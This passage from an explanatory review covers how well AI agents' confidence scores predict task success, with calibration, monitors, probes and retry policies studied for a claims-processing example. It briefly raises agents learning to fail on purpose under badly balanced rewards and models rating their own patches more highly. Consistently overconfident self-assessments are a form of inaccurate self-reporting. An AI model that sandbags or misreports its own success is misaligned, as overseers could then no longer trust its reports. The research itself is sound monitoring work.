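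This general doubt improved calibration. The ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 0.32 at the first checkpoint to 0.19 at the third, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so the model got no better at telling which attempts would succeed. Someone who looked only at the ECE would have wrongly concluded that it had improved at this.

The rebound in confidence after the work is harder to interpret because the final prediction came from a run that had seen the patch but not the difficulties in producing it. A tidy patch can raise confidence. In one task, the model had to add a display setting to a web browser. Before the work, it gave a 45% chance of success and said it did not know the browser engine's exact name for the setting. After seeing a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

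Predictions made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 compared with 0.51 to 0.58. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant. The overconfidence is much too large to be due to chance. If models released since then solve more of these tasks, the gap between predicted and actual success could shrink even if they judge their own work no better.

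### Why rescaling cannot improve the ranking

Kaddour and colleagues also recalibrated the predictions that GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work. They used Platt scaling, which passes every score through one curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$p' = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Here $p$ is the original score, $p'$ is the new one, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the fitting procedure chooses $a$ and $b$ to match observed success. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01.

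With $a = 0.2$ and $b = -0.85$, for example, scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 become 0.40, 0.34 and 0.30. The new scores are much closer to a success rate of 35%, but the AUROC stays at 0.58 because the curve always rises when $a$ is positive, which keeps the scores in the same order. Recalibration likewise left the ranking of Alves and Vermeersch's probe unchanged.

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 is also less impressive than it sounds. When scores rank tasks poorly, recalibration moves them all closer to the average success rate, and giving every task that average as its score produces an ECE of zero. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate by about five percentage points.

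If the claims firm's agent gave such scores, the firm would know that roughly a third of the decisions were right, but no score would come near its threshold of 0.92, so it would have to review every decision.

### Asking the model to find bugs

For two of the models, changing the prompt helped more than rescaling. Kaddour and colleagues told the model to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate, instead of asking whether the patch was correct. In one task, a patch that ultimately failed added a field to a list in a library catalogue's search code. With the ordinary prompt, the model called the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. When told to look for bugs, it reported that another function would still leave the field out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

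The table shows two separate effects. Lowering every confidence estimate by the same amount improves calibration when a model is overconfident, but the ranking improves only when estimates fall more for failures than for successes.

| Model | Drop in confidence on successes | Drop on failures | ECE, ordinary prompt and bug prompt | AUROC, ordinary prompt and bug prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.42, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.55 |
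| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.37, 0.24 | 0.55, 0.64 |

The bug prompt acted as a crude recalibration for GPT-5.2-Codex. It seems to have helped the other two models find real faults, but with only 100 tasks, their improvements could be due to chance. All three models were still overconfident by at least 20 points. The prompt raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, still far below the $10 the claims firm pays for a human review.

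Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. A second model is therefore a weak check when both are optimistic about the same difficult tasks.

Models might also overrate their own work. In a smaller test with 25 patches, GPT-5.2-Codex had an average confidence of 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's. But Gemini was also more confident in the GPT patches, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. The GPT patches may have been better, or just looked better. Both models were too confident about both sets, which favouritism can't explain.

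### Search agents and the last step

Agents that search the web gave much better confidence scores, but only at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on three sets of questions. Two sets, one in English and one in Chinese, require long searches for obscure facts, and the third, Humanity's Last Exam, contains expert-level questions from many subjects. The agent could search Google and read pages, with up to 80 actions per attempt, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

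Verbal confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the last step. Halfway through the task, neither it nor any of the four scores based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all five were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Training a classifier on all five scores did not help.

Average confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts eventually succeeded. The main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information, and a search can be useful in an attempt that fails, so the wording may explain part of this 46-point gap. It does not explain the low AUROC. Li and colleagues tried two other prompts that asked about the final answer, using one model and two sets of questions, and the ranking was again weak early on and much better at the end.

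The search agents' final confidence averaged 65%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34. These scores were badly calibrated but ranked the attempts well, so recalibration could make them useful. The coding agents showed the reverse pattern.

### Changes of search direction

Li and colleagues attribute the poor early scores to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence. It then searched for the Nobel laureate's school, and then for both clues together, while its confidence fell to 55%. That last search led to the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence rose to 95%. The early scores applied to searches the agent later abandoned, so they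 could hardly predict the result.

Agents often changed direction. A program that looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one in 87% of attempts at the English search questions, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before an agent's last change of direction, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

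Question difficulty alone could explain this pattern if harder questions cause both more switching and worse scores. To check this, the researchers sorted questions by how many of eight attempts succeeded. The AUROC rose after the last switch in every group, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

That rules out difficulty as the whole explanation, but not the passage of time. Steps after the last switch are closer to the end, when the agent has read more pages and may already have found the answer. Comparing them with equally late steps in attempts without a switch would help separate the effect of switching from the effect of time.

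### Why the coding and search results differ

The search agents' final scores were far better than those in the coding experiment. The difficulty of judging code may not explain the gap, because Li and colleagues also found good scores when they tested three of their models on TerminalBench, a set of 89 tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer.

| Task and model | AUROC halfway | AUROC at the end |
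|---|---|---|
| Web search and expert questions, average of five models | At most 0.60 | 0.85 |
| TerminalBench, GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| TerminalBench, Qwen3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| TerminalBench, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Path switching may explain why scores became useful earlier on TerminalBench than in web search. Commands on TerminalBench change files, which limits what the agent can do next. Only half of the TerminalBench attempts contained a switch, with an average of about two. Path switching doesn't explain the low final AUROCs on SWE-bench Pro, where an agent also changes files.

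A likelier reason is that the scores were based on different evidence. Li and colleagues asked for a score from the agent doing the work, which had seen the output of its commands. The final predictions on SWE-bench Pro came from a reviewer that saw only the patch and could not run it. This can't be the full explanation, because the reviewers that judged attempts partway through saw the trajectory and still ranked them poorly.

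The tasks also differ in how fully an agent can check its answer. An agent that finds a possible headmaster can check him against every clue in the question, but a patch has to pass tests that may cover cases the agent never considered. The range of difficulty matters too, because a mix of very easy and very hard tasks is easier to rank than tasks of similar difficulty. The SWE-bench Pro figures are also imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex after the work runs from 0.46 to 0.70, although even its upper end is below all the final figures in the other experiments.

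For the claims firm, this suggests asking the agent that did the work how confident it is once it has finished, and designing the task so the agent can check its result against the documents. No experiment has yet compared a working agent with a read-only reviewer on the same tasks, so the firm would have to test both.

### Training each step on the final outcome

A developer could also train the agent to better predict at each step whether it will succeed. Hathidara did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B in three simulated settings: household tasks (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and a shopping site (WebShop). Hathidara labeled every step in a recorded attempt 1 if the attempt had succeeded and 0 if it had failed. The reward included a Brier term that compared the confidence stated at each step with this label.

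| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence with the effect of step number and length removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In two of the three settings, a formula that ignored the agent's confidence and used only the step number and the length of its output did better than the result in the second row, although the improvement there looks large.

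A step counter can do so well because failed attempts tend to last longer. Suppose every successful attempt takes 10 steps and every failed one takes 50. A score that falls with each step will rank a random step from a success above a random step from a failure 90% of the time. Four fifths of the failure's steps come after step 10 and always rank lower, while the rest are as likely to rank higher as lower. But every attempt has the same score at step 5, so the score can't be used to decide which attempts to stop.

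To remove this effect, Hathidara fitted a formula that predicted the stated confidence from step number and length, then subtracted the prediction. The remainder still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training, so the agent had learned something beyond counting steps. The WebShop figure is the least certain because it depends on about 20 successes.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

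Even a score that doesn't depend on the step number may reflect only how hard the task is. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts at easy tasks and 10% of attempts at hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A score that is high for every easy task and low for every hard one has an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives all attempts at the same task the same value, so among those attempts its AUROC is 0.50.

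Evaluators can remove the effect of task difficulty by running the agent several times on each task and comparing successes only with failures on the same task. Comparing confidence scores only at the same step number also removes the effect of the attempt's length. If the scores still rank successes above failures, they predict the outcome of the individual attempt.

Hathidara trained the agent on live household tasks with four versions of the reward, then made these comparisons. The table covers the first three steps of each attempt.

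| What the AUROC compares | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Tasks, by their average confidence | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

Most of the gain came from recognising difficult tasks sooner. In a test on 64 tasks without random sampling, the untrained agent always stated 50% confidence at its first step. After training, its first score gave some indication of which tasks it would fail. Training did not clearly improve how well the scores separated successful from failed attempts at the same task. On tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, the AUROC for this separation fell slightly with all four rewards, by amounts that chance could explain.

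The training method helps explain this. If all of an agent's attempts at a task fail, the reward favours low confidence at every step of every attempt. This teaches the agent to recognise the task, but gives it no successful attempt to compare with the failed ones.

In the text adventures, the trained agent's AUROC among attempts at the same game was only 0.51, which is close to guessing. Training had raised it by 0.07 over the first three steps, but an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format had 0.52.

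On the household tasks, the ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning to state low confidence, since only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent still completed about 20% of tasks, so there was no sign that it had learned to fail on purpose, as agents can when the reward is badly balanced.

Much larger studies of coding agents also found that an agent's early steps did little to predict whether it would succeed. Shi and Assunção used 3,492 attempts by seven models at 500 programming tasks. A score based only on how many other models had failed a task predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.92. Classifiers that read the first 20 steps of the trajectory reached about 0.62, and adding their output to task difficulty and model ability did not measurably improve the predictions.

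*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 attempts by AI agents, including many repeated attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, a trained monitor was no better than chance at ranking attempts at the same task, with an AUROC of 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51). In the largest group of attempts, 88% of the agents had run a test by then, and a third had edited code.

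These results cover particular monitors, most of them simple, so a better monitor might detect signals they missed. There may also be little signal to detect early in a task, because an agent's outputs are partly random. If a random choice at step 40 decides the outcome, no score at step 10 can predict it.

### Reading whole trajectories or internal states

A developer can compute a confidence score from the record of an agent's work instead of asking the agent for one. Zhang, Xiong and Wu take the token probabilities from every step and reduce them to 48 features. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how steady it is within a step, what the first and last steps look like, and how long the trajectory is. A simple linear model then turns the features into a score.

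On Humanity's Last Exam, this reduced the ECE from 0.66 for verbal confidence to 0.03. The AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so most of the benefit was again in calibration. The AUROC rose more on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 0.59 to 0.71. When the researchers trained the model on multiple-choice questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE was 0.50.

Step counting may account for part of the performance here too. Across seven question sets combined, all 48 features together had an AUROC of 0.84, while the five that recorded only the number of steps and the amount of text reached 0.78.

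In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the model's internal state instead. One of their probes averages the state at the end of each action, and another measures how the state changes from step to step. They tested three small coding models on Bash commands, database queries and Python problems. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of the two probes had the highest AUROC, between 0.70 and 0.84. The 48 features scored 0.58 to 0.80 on the same attempts.

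Each model attempted each task only once, so the probes may have learned to recognise easy tasks rather than good attempts. The tasks were also short, with at most 10 turns. The method adds almost no computation but, like other probes, works only with models whose internals are accessible.

### Stopping early or retrying after completion

An operator can respond to a low confidence score by stopping the agent mid-task, or let it finish and then decide whether to try again. Stopping early may save tokens, but it can also end an attempt that was about to succeed, and a new attempt has to repeat the work already done. If each task has a limit of 75,000 tokens, stopping an agent after 20,000 leaves 55,000 for the next attempt.

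Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded attempts to work out what different restart policies would have achieved. Restarting attempts with low scores solved up to two percentage points more tasks than restarting the same share at random. Nearly all the advantage came from not restarting easy tasks. Choosing which attempts to restart within a task contributed between −0.1 and +0.2 points. In 216 of 224 combinations of token limit and threshold, letting the agent continue solved more tasks than either policy, at a lower average cost.

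If a score reflects only the difficulty of the task, using it to give up after 20,000 tokens makes little sense, because the operator could have declined the task before using any. The claims firm would do better to estimate each claim's difficulty in advance and send the hardest ones straight to staff.

Early stopping can still save money when an operator accepts a few lost successes. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a small monitor that limits the share of successful attempts it wrongly stops. Srinivasan and colleagues report that it saved 15% to 20% of tokens with that limit at 5%. With the limit at 25%, restarting from nothing raised one model's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while restarting with the first attempt's edits raised it to 71.8%. Keeping work from the first attempt can therefore matter more than the monitor itself.

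The search experiments also support waiting. The table shows the results of flagging every attempt with confidence below a threshold. On average, 62% of all attempts failed.

| Threshold | Halfway: flagged attempts that fail | Halfway: failures flagged | At the end: flagged attempts that fail | At the end: failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% | 62% | 95% | 46% |
| 0.90 | 64% | 96% | 88% | 76% |

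Halfway through a task, a flagged attempt was hardly more likely to fail than any other. In a test with one agent, a separate model that monitored for repeated unsuccessful searches did somewhat better. Its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

Li and colleagues then compared two ways of using the scores. The first, from Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, makes the agent stop and reconsider its next action whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. The second lets the agent finish, then restarts it if its final confidence is below 0.90, with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, retrying after completion was more accurate for both models and all three question sets. Accuracy kept rising as the researchers allowed more retries, up to ten attempts in total.

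Retrying works because the same agent often succeeds on one attempt and fails on another. In repeated attempts with two older models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in results to differences between runs and 53% to task difficulty. Difficulty makes retrying risky, because when a task is beyond the agent's ability, a retry mainly adds another chance for a wrong answer to receive a high confidence score.

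Suppose the threshold passes 80% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, which is close to what the table implies for a threshold of 0.90 at the end. On a hard type of claim, the agent is right in only 5% of attempts.

| Out of 100 difficult claims | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 24 | 82 |
| Claims sent to staff | 72 | 4 |

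A benchmark that counts only right answers would show a large improvement, even though the claims firm, which loses 125 dollars on each undetected error, would be far worse off. The example assumes that attempts are independent, but the same basic problem arises whenever someone picks the highest of several scores. A vendor paid for each claim that passes could exploit this by retrying without telling the firm. The firm should therefore limit retries, record all of them, and set its threshold using answers that went through the same retry process.

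Retrying also requires that the first attempt did no lasting harm. A search agent can start again because it has only read web pages. A claims agent can't if it has already paid a customer or sent a refusal, so it should prepare the payment or letter but send neither until its final answer has passed the confidence check.
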